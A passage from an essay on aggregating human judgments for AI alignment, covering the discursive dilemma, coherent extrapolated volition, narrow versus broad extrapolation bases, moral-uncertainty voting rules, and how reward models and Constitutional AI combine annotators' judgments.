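The differences were statistically significant but small, and the majority-backed reason did better than both sets of grounds in only 7 of the 14 cases. A reason that more judges accept may also be more convincing on its merits, whatever people think about group minds. The evidence is too limited to settle that argument, but it suggests that people who inherit a set of split judgments rely more on the parts a majority endorsed, and don't simply treat the whole as one person's reasoning.

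A court can also reduce the number of dilemmas by resolving fewer disputes. Hitt's later book, *Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court*, describes a trade-off in which a court that resolves many disputes will sometimes contradict itself or fail to give a majority reason, while a court that insists on consistent doctrine will leave many disputes unresolved. A low rate of conflict may therefore partly reflect which questions a court agrees to answer.

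### What can we infer about eight billion people?

We can't assume that the rate on the Supreme Court would hold for humankind. The Court consists of nine lawyers with similar training who largely choose the questions they answer, and List's results show that the rate can differ greatly between small and large groups even when the distribution of views is the same. The Californian ballots come from a population large enough for chance to matter little, but they cover a single county and record votes on separate measures instead of judgments on connected propositions. Liu and Xia say that a shortage of data has held back empirical work in general, because many classic applications are rare, sensitive and confidential.

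A survey could close some of that gap for present-day opinion. Because the distribution of views matters rather than the number of people, a truly random sample of 10,000 could estimate the share holding each combination of views to within about one percentage point. Each respondent would have to answer questions about p, q, c and the link between them. The survey could not directly measure extrapolated volitions, which might be distributed quite differently.

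An AI that acted on humanity's values would also face many connected questions, so it would run into a conflict before long even if the rate on each question were low. Suppose there were 20 unrelated conclusions, each resting on its own pair of premises and each with the one-in-eight chance of conflict that follows from treating all divisions of opinion as equally likely. The chance of at least one conflict would be 93 per cent.

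## Would better-informed and more reflective people still produce the conflict?

Estimates of how often the conflict arises are based on people's current views, which extrapolation would change. But making the three camps on longer lives more rational would not be enough to resolve their conflict, because none of their members makes a mistake in logic. The contradiction appears only in the combined votes, and it ends only if enough people change their minds about p or q. Whether they would change their minds depends on why they disagree.

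### Facts and fairness

In one version of the example, the camps share the same values. Everyone thinks longer lives are good if the extra years are healthy, and fair if young people can still find homes and jobs. The second camp rejects q because it expects old people to keep their homes and jobs. The last camp rejects p because it expects people to spend the extra years ill. These disagreements are about economics and medicine. If everyone learned the facts, they would all make the same judgments on p and q, whatever the facts turned out to be, and the conflict would end.

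In another version, everyone already knows that the extra years would be healthy and that the old would keep the best homes and jobs for decades longer, though each generation would get its turn. The first and last camps call this fair because everyone gets an equal share over a lifetime. The second camp thinks fairness means giving things to those who need them most, and it thinks the young need the homes and jobs more. The last camp also thinks a good life has a certain shape, which another eighty years would spoil. The votes are the same as before, but no further fact about housing or health will change them. More reflection might change them if one side found that its principle had consequences it could not accept, but it might not.

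Real disputes mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people would come to agree about what is good, notes that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about whether euthanasia should be legal, for instance, only because they expect legalization to have different effects on society.

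Knowledge can also create the conflict. Imagine a population that accepts p, q and c unanimously because everyone believes the treatment has no drawbacks. People then learn that the treatment slowly erases memories of early life and that the old will keep their houses. One third decide that the loss of memory makes longer lives bad for those who live them, one third decide that the housing problem makes them unfair, and the rest mind neither. The population now has a discursive dilemma. The shift in opinion can be small, since in one of List's examples a fall from 51 to 49 per cent in the share who accept both premises makes a conflict almost certain in a large group.

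### Would ideal advisors agree?

Convergence matters most to philosophers who define morality by what idealized people would approve. Adler reviews four of them. For Roderick Firth, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer is an otherwise normal person who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine anything, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Peter Railton suggests that something is wrong if people in general, with full information and equal concern for everyone affected, would refuse to allow it in their basic scheme of cooperation.

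Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant information. On his account, an act is wrong if it breaks the moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for their society. Brandt saw that they might not all support the same code, and suggested that "wrong" could then refer to the code the speaker would support if fully rational.

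Michael Smith argues that better-informed and more reflective people must agree. His argument needs the assumption Adler calls *Ordering Convergence*, that idealized advisors cannot rank the same options differently. If this is true, combining their views poses no problem, since they all share the same ranking.

Smith starts from the idea that fully rational people can justify their desires, and that other people could also recognise such a justification. If two advisors have the same information, reason equally well and know this about each other, but rank two options differently, each can see that an equally good reasoner with the same evidence is not persuaded. So neither can regard their own ranking as justified, and at least one of them is not fully rational.

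Adler replies that this works only if a justification may not refer to the person who gives it. One person may prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the aesthetic values she has had since childhood, while another prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason. Each can understand the other's justification without changing their mind. Smith therefore has to exclude such reasons, but Adler finds nothing in the concept of rationality that clearly excludes them. On a view that goes back to Hume and is common in economics, preferences only have to be consistent with one another to be rational, so a person can rationally prefer to eat a saucer of mud.

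Advisors who are required to be impartial can still disagree. Adler imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher income taxes for the sake of equality, even if this substantially reduces overall well-being. She does so because equality fits the values she and her parents have always held. Somebody else could be just as impartial and put overall well-being first.

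Smith could answer that "rational" refers to something stricter than most speakers realise, as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. Adler concludes that it is reasonable either to accept or to reject Ordering Convergence. Smith's answer would be little help to the designers of an AI. If fully rational people agree by definition, then well-informed people who make no logical errors and still disagree are not yet fully rational, but the definition provides no method for making them so. They could go through the whole of Yudkowsky's extrapolation and still not be rational in Smith's sense.

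Smith also suggests at one point that if rational desires did not converge, there would be no moral facts. Adler sees no reason to believe this. People find moral disagreement all around them and still assert moral truths, and a rule such as his Unanimity Rule can yield some moral facts even when the advisors differ. A more modest argument is that human beings would converge because they share a genetic make-up. This fits a proposal whose extrapolation base is humankind, but it is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

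### How much agreement does Yudkowsky expect?

Yudkowsky does not rely on full convergence. He thinks it "quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory" of morality, so people will have to settle many moral questions by making decisions. He guesses that extrapolated volitions are more likely to converge where the need is more obvious, which may be enough for what he calls emergency first aid. But he takes seriously the possibility that extrapolated humanity would split into blocs of 80 and 20 per cent, and that the larger bloc would vote to disenfranchise the smaller. Extrapolation can even make a single person harder to predict, because millions of later choices may depend on what kind of person they decide to become.

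Arbital likewise calls it unlikely that all humans embody the same moral questions. It expresses the hope that people can still agree on the method, as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to trust experiments. But the scientists are asking about the same electron, whereas if Alice and Bob embody different moral questions, the method may correctly give each a different answer.

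Arbital advises that the AI should ignore the places where people's volitions fail to cohere. If volitions cohere nowhere, the designers have probably chosen a silly definition of extrapolation and should think again. But they should not try a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

This advice is hard to follow in a discursive dilemma, because the inconsistency comes from the majorities on p, q and c together, so there is no single place for the AI to ignore. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might have enough to act on if it were 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposition. But if a conclusion depends on four conditions, only a threshold of more than 80 per cent guarantees consistency, and that figure is in the middle of his range.

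### Growing apart

Extrapolation may also push people further apart, as Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, argues in his post *CEV* (short for coherent extrapolated volition). He says we learn very little about people's daily conduct from knowing that they are fundamentalist Christians, Marxists, extreme libertarians or utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being, since any of them may be rude or compassionate. We learn more about how they vote and which charities they support. If they had complete power to redesign the universe, their ideology would be the best guide to what they did, and the universe each of them made would usually be terrible for the others.

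Extrapolation moves people from the first kind of question towards the last. Armstrong worries most about the part where we become "more the people we wished we were", because people's ideals differ far more than their habits. Members of all three camps would probably treat an eighty-year-old's pneumonia, for example, but they disagree about letting everyone live to 200.

Forethought gives further reasons to expect this. People with different values now agree on health, wealth and autonomy because these are useful for almost any purpose. Some philosophers think a good life consists of pleasure and others think it consists of getting what one wants, but both groups favour curing diseases. With far more powerful technology, the first group might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants, which the second would think a poor life. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. People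 who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but over a hundred miles a slight difference in direction would take them far apart. Superintelligent advisers might not resolve the disagreement, since people could choose different advisers and different ways of reflecting.

One commenter on Armstrong's post replied that extrapolation should model what people would choose in concrete situations they might live through, if they expected the events that the AI expects. It should not tell a simulated fundamentalist that God does not exist and record the angry response. Modeling concrete choices would remove much of the abstract thinking in which ideologies differ most. The commenter had not formulated the issue explicitly before, and was unsure how to weigh people's stated decisions against their urges. The reply is a good one for the fundamentalist,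 whose mistake (if it is one) is about a fact. It is weaker for the camps that disagree about fairness, because they can picture the same crowded housing market in detail and still judge it differently.

Another commenter expected people to compromise on a joint plan instead of trying to defeat one another, and pointed to a historical trend towards cooperation. Someone objected that extrapolation is an algorithm, not a continuation of history. Others observed that social life makes people's behaviour converge much faster than their values. Forethought raises a similar doubt about the worldwide spread of liberal and democratic values, which may have resulted from which countries happened to industrialise first and win wars, from economic conditions that will not last, or from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years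 of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. So pressure can eventually change values as well as behaviour, but an AI that produced agreement in this way would be imposing values on people rather than discovering what they want.

Armstrong suggests combining humanity's volitions first and then extrapolating the result, which would take advantage of present agreement. But the three camps' present judgments contradict one another, so the AI would still need a rule for combining them, and would then extrapolate the views of a collective person created by that rule.

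### Is disagreement a kind of error?

Recent critics question whether a single set of values underlies human disagreement. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would all arrive at the same beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace with another axiom and still get a consistent geometry.

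Their main evidence is that some disagreements persist despite more education, information, time to think and freedom from domination. One of their examples is fairness, which different people take to mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for a traditional hierarchy. This counts against the idea that a little more schooling would bring agreement. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because extrapolation would change people far more than any school or debate has, and nobody has observed the result.

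Leibo and colleagues still distinguish disputes that better information might settle from clashes between value systems. But they would not assume convergence even on facts, because communities differ about what counts as evidence. Some rely on repeatable tests, and others on sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. This complicates the hopeful version of the life-extension example, because an AI that gave everyone "the facts" about health and housing would be applying one community's standards of evidence to all the others. That seems acceptable for the number of jobs in an economy, since the people concerned will eventually find out whether there are enough. It is much less clear what would count as correcting a religious belief about the purpose of a long life.

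In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky's proposal treats moral disagreement as misunderstanding or a lack of time to think. Their evidence includes his thought experiment about religious terrorists and an atheist who each consider building a superintelligence. As they read it, the two sides discover that they share one extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's text, the two sides agree only on the procedure. The terrorists accept it because they expect everyone to end up as Muslims, while the atheist expects everyone to end up as atheists and hopes the terrorists do not find out. People can thus agree to extrapolate the volition of all humanity while expecting opposite results, and the procedure may disappoint either side or both.

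Other recent work is also sceptical. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI should support human flourishing without assuming that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. *Against Coercion* (2026) observes that even experts, such as moral philosophers and legal scholars, could not now agree on one list of human values. It adds that each side could probably write down an internally coherent list, which would leave several competing lists to choose among. The three judges are in the same position, each with a coherent view of the contract.

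Leibo and colleagues recommend relying on institutions that let people live together despite deep disagreement, such as courts and legislatures, rather than on convergence. This is sensible advice, but such institutions can face the discursive dilemma themselves, because even if they keep the peace and keep the losing side engaged, they still need a rule for combining their members' judgments.

### How much agreement is enough?

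Avoiding the conflict takes much less than unanimity. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) calls it a misconception that the proposal requires everyone to agree on everything. People only need outcomes that satisfy them all. For example, two people who each want an apple have no dispute if there are two apples. Similarly, some people who reject q might accept it if there were plenty of homes and jobs. But abundance does not settle disputes about how other people should live, because someone can object to a policy even when everyone has enough.

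For judgments, how much agreement is needed depends on the rule. The table shows how many people in the three equal camps would have to change their minds before each rule gave consistent answers to all three questions.

| Rule | Smallest share who must change their minds |
|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | none |
| Simple majority on each question | just over one sixth |
| More than two thirds on each question | just over one third |
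| Unanimity on each question | two thirds |

Under simple majority voting, the conflict ends if just over a sixth of the population joins the first camp, because most people then accept c, or if just over a sixth give up p, because most people then reject p. Nearly half the population may still disagree with the result. More people must converge when a conclusion has more premises. If there are ten premises and each tenth of the population rejects a different one, just over 40 per cent must change their minds before the majorities are consistent.

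Whether the conflict arises depends more on how each person combines their views than on how many people agree. If 60 per cent of a population accept p, q and c and the other 40 per cent reject all three, the majority judgments are consistent even though the two groups disagree on every proposition. Reflection could therefore increase disagreement and still remove the conflict, provided the remaining disagreement fell along a single dimension, as in List's unidimensional alignment. If there are moral truths, making people more reliable judges of them could also remove the conflict long before everyone agreed, as the jury theorem implies.

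None of this can be checked in advance, because nobody knows how extrapolated views would be distributed. Designers who chose simple majority voting would be relying on reflection to move people's views in a helpful direction on every set of connected questions the AI faces. A safer rule would also have to give acceptable answers when reflection does not do this.

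## Would extrapolating only the designers avoid the conflict?

Nobody knows how extrapolated views would be distributed across humankind, so an AI project might prefer an extrapolation base whose views are easier to combine. The designers are the obvious candidates. They are few and probably share much of their education and outlook, so they seem less likely than eight billion people to split into camps like those in the life-extension example. If they also care about everyone else, their extrapolated volitions will include that concern, and the AI will look after everyone anyway.

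In the LessWrong post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, Phlebas (2011) makes a similar case for another small group, the winners of Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize. The more people's wishes conflict and the harder they are to predict, the harder it is to design a procedure that produces any result. A group with similar ideas and few opposing goals would keep both problems small. Phlebas adds that fallible programmers will write the first version of the procedure. They could study a small group in detail and test the procedure on it, so the result might reflect humanity's wishes better than a poor attempt to extrapolate everyone.

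Arbital raises the objection to its own proposal that extrapolating only the designers need not lose anything. If the people behind an AI project would decide on reflection to consult everybody, their extrapolated volitions will make that decision, and if they would decide against it, consulting everybody would have been a mistake by their own standards. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) thinks it would be wrong for a small group to decide the future directly. But he guesses that extrapolating him alone would give much the same result as extrapolating humanity, perhaps because his volition would choose to hand the decision to everyone.

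### How few is few enough?

The dilemma can arise with only three designers, because each could hold the view of a different camp. It is less likely if they are like-minded. If each designer has a 90 per cent chance of accepting p and, independently, a 90 per cent chance of accepting q, the majorities conflict about 4 per cent of the time. But with 20 unrelated conclusions of this kind, the chance of at least one conflict is about 55 per cent.

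With the same probabilities, a team of three is more likely to face a conflict than a population of billions, because two unusual members can outvote the third. In the population, 81 per cent would accept both premises, so a clear majority would accept c and there would be almost no chance of a conflict.

Two designers could also conflict. If one accepts p and q and the other accepts only p, they are tied on both q and c. They could agree that one of them always wins ties, but that designer's judgments would then settle everything. Only extrapolating a single person is guaranteed to avoid conflict between members. In the impossibility theorems, this is a dictatorship, which can be coherent but is responsive to only one person. Adler similarly notes that combining the moral preferences of ideal advisors is trivial if there is only one advisor.

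Phlebas rejects extrapolating from only one person because that person might be a psychopath, whose humane side might not win out even with more knowledge and thought. A larger group reduces this risk only because the other members can outweigh the psychopath. To do that, they need a rule for settling disagreements, and the discursive dilemma is a problem for such rules.

### Caring about people or deferring to them

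Designers can take everyone into account by caring about their welfare or by deferring to their judgments about what is right. Adler treats these as separate problems. We combine interests by asking how well off each person would be, and the relevant evidence is what each person wants for their own life. We combine moral judgments by asking what people think would be right from an impartial point of view.

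Suppose there is a single designer, Ruth, who accepts p, q and c in a world divided into the three camps. If she cares about welfare, her AI will estimate how longer lives would affect each person, now and in later generations. It will have to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses, but it can take the weights from Ruth's moral view. It does not need to combine anyone's judgments on p, q or c. It may well extend lives, in which case two thirds of the population will think it is doing wrong.

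If Ruth wants to defer to people's judgments instead, she needs a rule for combining them. The possible rules have the same drawbacks as they would if everyone were in the base, so the conflict still arises, but in her own deliberation rather than in the base.

This weakens the claim that a narrow base avoids the conflict without drawbacks. If Soares's volition handed the decision to humanity, the AI would face humanity's disagreements. It could avoid them only by not deferring to people on the questions that divide them. Ruth might combine the two approaches, for example by relying on welfare for p and deferring to the population on q. But she would then be choosing the premises and who judges each one, which is what makes the premise-based procedure contentious.

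An extrapolated Ruth would know more than today's programmers, so she might choose a better rule. An AI that extrapolated everyone could also improve its rule, because Yudkowsky wants the first version of the procedure to be able to rewrite itself. However intelligent Ruth became, she could not find a rule that met all the conditions of the impossibility theorems.

One commenter on Soares's post argues that no procedure is neutral, because there are many ways to extrapolate the same people and the standards we use to choose between them are themselves preferences. The designers will therefore influence the future no matter whose values are extrapolated, which the commenter thinks is fine. Yudkowsky also accepts that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". But designers who choose how to count people's judgments still have less control over the outcome than designers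 who count only their own.

### A vote inside one mind

A single person may not have a single set of values. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, examines the common assumption that a person's choices are easier to understand than a group's. *Plural identities and preference formation* considers someone whose values have no common scale and leave some options unranked. It finds that slightly modified versions of Arrow's conditions still make one part of the person's identity a dictator over the rest.

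A person may also be unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) recommend weighting how much is at stake according to each theory by how likely that theory is to be true. That is impossible if a theory only ranks actions. They suggest that Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone, without measuring how much worse. Theories may also lack a common scale. If killing one person would save fifty, a theory based on rights forbids it and utilitarianism requires it, but nothing shows whether the stakes are higher according to one theory or the other.

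For theories that only rank options, they treat the choice as an election in which each theory gets a vote weighted by the person's confidence in it. In one example, Jason, a manager at a sales company, has to choose between three applicants: a single mother with no other chance of work, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and a young black man from a poor background who has other options. Jason divides his confidence between three moral views.

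| Moral view | Confidence | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion matters most | 30% | mother | graduate | young man |
| Qualifications matter most | 30% | graduate | young man | mother |
| Benefit to society matters most | 40% | young man | mother | graduate |

Compared in pairs, the mother beats the graduate by 70 to 30, the graduate beats the young man by 60 to 40, and the young man beats the mother by 70 to 30. Jason has a Condorcet cycle in his own mind, even though each of the three views is consistent.

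He could follow the view he finds most likely, which would make that view a dictator over the others. MacAskill and his colleagues reject this because of another case, in which Julia, a judge, is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She has 35 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism that favours a conviction, 34 per cent in a common-sense morality that favours a retrial, and 31 per cent in a theory that favours an acquittal. Under her favourite theory, she should convict him. Yet all three theories rank a retrial first or second, and the other two rank a conviction last.

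MacAskill and colleagues instead defend the *Borda rule*, which gives an option one point for every option a theory ranks below it, weighted by confidence in that theory. It favours the retrial in Julia's case. In Jason's, the young man gets 110 points, the mother 100 and the graduate 90. The usual alternatives in voting theory choose any option that beats all the others in one-on-one comparisons, and add a further rule for cycles. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because becoming more confident in a theory could lead to a choice that is worse by that theory's standards.

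The Borda rule gives up independence, since the comparison between two applicants can depend on where a third ranks. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, also objects that it seems to treat a bare ranking as a measure of how much better one option is than another. He prefers a rule based on strong victories in pairwise comparisons. In a simple cycle like Jason's, that rule excludes nobody, because each applicant beats one rival and loses to the other. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines Borda voting for AI systems in a society whose members hold different values, so a rule borrowed from elections may again be applied to a problem about many people.

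The discursive dilemma can also arise within one mind. Suppose Ruth is no longer sure of her views and divides her confidence equally among three moral theories, each matching one camp's views. If she accepted whatever most of her confidence supported, she would accept p and q and reject c.

But the comparison between a mind and an electorate has limits. MacAskill and his colleagues point out that theories, unlike voters, need not count equally. A theory has no right to a fair share of influence, so Jason wrongs nobody if he follows one theory on everything or drops one. They also note that a person may have to combine theories that only rank options with theories that measure how much better one option is than another, while people who study voting usually assume that all voters provide the same kind of information.

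A more important difference is that one person can revise several criteria together. When Jason notices the cycle, he can ask whether compassion should matter in hiring, or whether he has misunderstood what it requires. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, work out which the person would enjoy most, or explain that the preferences are circular and ask again. Explaining the discursive dilemma to the three camps would not help in the same way, because each camp's own views are already consistent.

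Extrapolation would include much of this kind of revision, so a single extrapolated designer would probably reach a coherent view. That view could still depend on which criterion gave way. Two designers who now divide their confidence identically might resolve the conflict over c in opposite ways, and how everyone's lives were treated would then depend on which designer was extrapolated.

In *Collective Rationality, Agency and Consequentialism*, Hausman argues that a group can sometimes have cyclical preferences without being irrational, and that the same considerations apply to individuals, who must still make choices when their preferences are cyclical. If he is right, a single person's values need not be as orderly as the case for a narrow base assumes.

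### Who would fight over the base?

Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone have little to do with consistency. One is that the designers deserve no larger vote than anybody else, and another is that a narrow base would give people a motive to fight over who is in it. He imagines Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he own the world. Other people may want Yudkowsky to favour them instead, but he will delete their own names from any advice they give him, so the best general policy they can recommend is that he ignore claims like Dennis's. By the same test, he would want terrorists building an AI to include the whole world rather than only their allies, so he should do the same.

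Phlebas is not persuaded by this test and is willing to judge that terrorists would be a worse base than humanity and Nobel laureates a better one. Phlebas also argues that leaving people out at the start would be a tiny harm compared with all the happiness and suffering at stake, and that a selective base might later choose to include everyone.

But every project can reason this way about its own favourites. One commenter compared extrapolating only a selected group to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The commenter pointed out that several teams were already trying to build general AI in 2011, and that none of them had adopted Phlebas's choice.

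Arbital uses a similar argument to explain why its case for excluding animals from the base does not also justify excluding everyone except the designers. Excluded people, unlike animals, can get angry and withdraw their support. Also, before anyone knows the results, Alice can give Carol little reason to extrapolate Alice but not Bob, so they might as well agree to extrapolate everyone. A commenter on the Arbital page replied that removing the motive to fight requires giving each person enough influence to keep them cooperating. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who could cause the most trouble. This is a good objection, because the wish to avoid conflict supports a broad base, but equal votes need the separate argument that nobody deserves more than anyone else.

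In other replies on LessWrong, commenters object to choosing laureates because they differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to supply anyway, and because winning a science prize is little evidence of good character. Yudkowsky had given a similar answer to someone who suggested that a rare group might have a better vision than the majority. He argued that extrapolation should find that vision if most people would come to share it once they were wiser. Otherwise, the AI would still need somebody's judgment about which vision is better.

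Phlebas also doubted that a project could scan seven billion brains before switching on its AI. A commenter suggested choosing people by lottery, which would solve the practical problem and give everyone an equal chance of inclusion. But a large random sample would reproduce humanity's divisions, including any discursive dilemma.

Another commenter saw no reason, apart from politics, for the creators to extrapolate anyone but themselves. Phlebas answered that a kind programmer would rather rely on a thousand kind strangers than on himself and 999 psychopaths. The first commenter conceded that creators might trust some outsiders more than their own colleagues, but added that each colleague would then want to include different outsiders. The team would then have to combine its members' judgments about whom to include, even if it had restricted the group to avoid combining judgments.

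The discursive dilemma weakens the case for a broad base, since an AI may be unable to follow the majority on p, q and c together. But it does not show that a narrow base is better. The premise-based procedure follows the majority on p and q and overrules it only on c. An AI that extrapolated only its designers would use nobody else's judgment on any of the three, except where the designers chose to defer. The dilemma also gives no reason to think the designers' judgments are more likely to be right.

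The drawback of including everyone would be more serious if it left the AI unable to act. Phlebas argues that including everyone protects every group only if the procedure is so sensitive to individuals that it does almost nothing. That is a fair criticism of a rule that gives everyone a veto, but other rules give people outside the team a say without a veto, such as the one that accepts the best-supported judgments first and skips any that contradict them.

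Designers may still have good reason to keep some control, because extrapolated humanity might choose something terrible. Arbital suggests extrapolating everyone, then letting the contributors' extrapolated volitions accept or reject the result as a whole, but not change its details. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any parts of people's volitions that would ignore others if given unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This fits Yudkowsky's principle that programmers may stop the AI but not steer it.

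A single yes-or-no vote on a finished result cannot produce a discursive dilemma, so even a divided team could decide by majority. With such a vote, the team could stop an AI from acting on a terrible result, but it would still need a rule for combining everyone's judgments before there was any result to vote on.

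## Do present methods of training AI on many people's judgments meet the same conflict?

Nobody can yet extrapolate a person's volition, but AI companies already combine many people's judgments when they train language models, the systems behind chatbots. They do this in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators compare answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. In *Constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge and revise its own answers. Members of the public can help draft the constitution.

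Choosing principles for a model resembles voting on premises, and comparing its answers resembles voting on conclusions. Suppose the three camps on longer lives did both. Two thirds would accept that longer lives are a benefit, and two thirds would accept that they are fair to later generations, so a model trained to reason from both principles would recommend extending lives. But two thirds of the same people would prefer an answer that opposes extending lives to one that recommends it, so a model trained on their comparisons would give the opposite advice.

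The comparison with the two procedures is only an analogy, though the literature supports part of it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Constitutional AI as a move from combining preferences to combining judgments about principles and how they apply. It cites List and Pettit and adds that consistency and completeness then become central concerns.

### How comparisons become a score

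Annotators can compare only a tiny share of the answers a model might give, so developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain what kind of vote this amounts to in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

The standard method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, r(y) and r(z). The chance is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))), so equal scores give 50 per cent and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

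Suppose there are unlimited comparisons and every answer can have its own score. If an answer wins more or less often than its score predicts, raising or lowering the score accordingly improves the fit. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank the answers by how often each beats a randomly chosen rival. This is the Borda rule, which MacAskill and his colleagues use to combine moral theories.

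Many developers first reduce the annotators' choices on each pair of answers to the majority choice. A win with 51 per cent of the votes then counts as much as a unanimous one, and the scores rank answers by how many other answers they beat in majority votes. Voting theorists call this the *Copeland rule*.

Under either rule, the scores form a consistent ranking, because numbers can't go round in a circle. The preferences behind them can. Imagine that a user asks whether scientists should try to let people live to 150, and that a model offers three answers, one arguing for it, one balanced and one arguing against. The annotators fall into three groups:

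- 40 per cent prefer the answer in favour, then the balanced one, then the one against.
- 35 per cent prefer the balanced answer, then the one against, then the one in favour.
- 25 per cent prefer the answer against, but would rather read a clear argument in favour than a balanced answer.

| Comparison | Actual share preferring the first answer | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| In favour or balanced | 65% | 48% |
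| Balanced or against | 75% | 58% |
| Against or in favour | 60% | 43% |

The majorities form a Condorcet cycle. On average, the balanced answer wins 55 per cent of its comparisons, the answer in favour 52.5 per cent and the answer against 42.5 per cent. The balanced answer therefore gets the highest score, although 65 per cent of the annotators prefer the answer in favour to it. A population with no cycle would produce the same scores if its actual shares matched the last column, so nobody could tell from the scores which population supplied the comparisons. If the developers had recorded only majority choices, each answer would have beaten one rival, so all three would have the same score.

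The method avoids the cycle by giving up independence, so the ranking of two answers depends on which others are in the comparison. Suppose the model also produces a paraphrase of the answer in favour, and annotators split evenly between the two versions. Each version now ranks above the balanced answer, winning 51.7 per cent of its comparisons against 48.3 per cent. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies especially relevant to language models, which easily produce many versions of one answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone has to decide how to measure that resemblance.

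Another approach, *Nash learning from human feedback*, does not use the score. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat, on average, in a majority comparison. In the example, the model would argue in favour 50 per cent of the time, argue against 30 per cent of the time and give the balanced answer the other 20 per cent. The mixture preserves the disagreement, but two users who ask the same question may get opposite advice.

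A single score also doesn't make answers to *different* questions consistent with each other. Suppose annotators from the three camps compare "yes" and "no" as answers to three questions: whether longer lives are good, whether they are fair, and whether an AI should extend them. When each question has only two answers, the Borda and Copeland rules both follow the majority. The reward model would therefore give higher scores to "yes", "yes" and "no", and the language model would learn to give the contradictory answers of the discursive dilemma. In this case, learning from comparisons no longer resembles the conclusion-based procedure, because the annotators have also voted on the premises.

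In practice, one function with shared parameters must score all answers to all questions, so training on one comparison also affects the scores of other answers. This might remove some contradictions, but it can also cause new failures. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, in the simple case where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, the best fit to all the comparisons can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

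### Filling the gap between principles and answers

In the life-extension example, everyone agrees that p and q together settle c. A language model's constitution seldom links its principles to a conclusion in this way. Principles such as "be objective" and "be easy to understand" don't entail any particular answer, and they can favour different ones. They rarely contradict each other outright, so a conflict is more likely to produce an answer that most people would reject than an inconsistency in the document.

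Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much a system's choices depend on how it applies its principles. They used language models to extract principles from three sets of people's choices between answers, then applied the same principles to new pairs in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, each relevant principle counted as one vote, and the answer with more votes won. The two methods picked the same answer only 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Rewriting the principles to make them clearer and more widely applicable raised agreement to 78 per cent.

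The choice of model matters too. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for repeated judgments by the same model. These principles came from language models, not a public vote, but a publicly chosen list also leaves the model to weigh its principles against one another if nobody has voted on how to do so. Whoever chooses the model then has much the same power as someone who decides how the premises determine the conclusion.

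Inferring principles from choices is just as hard. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers both politely ask what this means, and an annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator explained that the shorter answer, which asked the user to rephrase the question in English, seemed dismissive. From the choice alone, it would be natural to infer that answers should be detailed.

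*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences record what people chose but not why, and that principles written as ordinary text have too little structure for reliable moral reasoning. If this is right, neither method collects people's views on which reasons support which conclusions, and the premise-based procedure needs those views.

### What developers have asked the public

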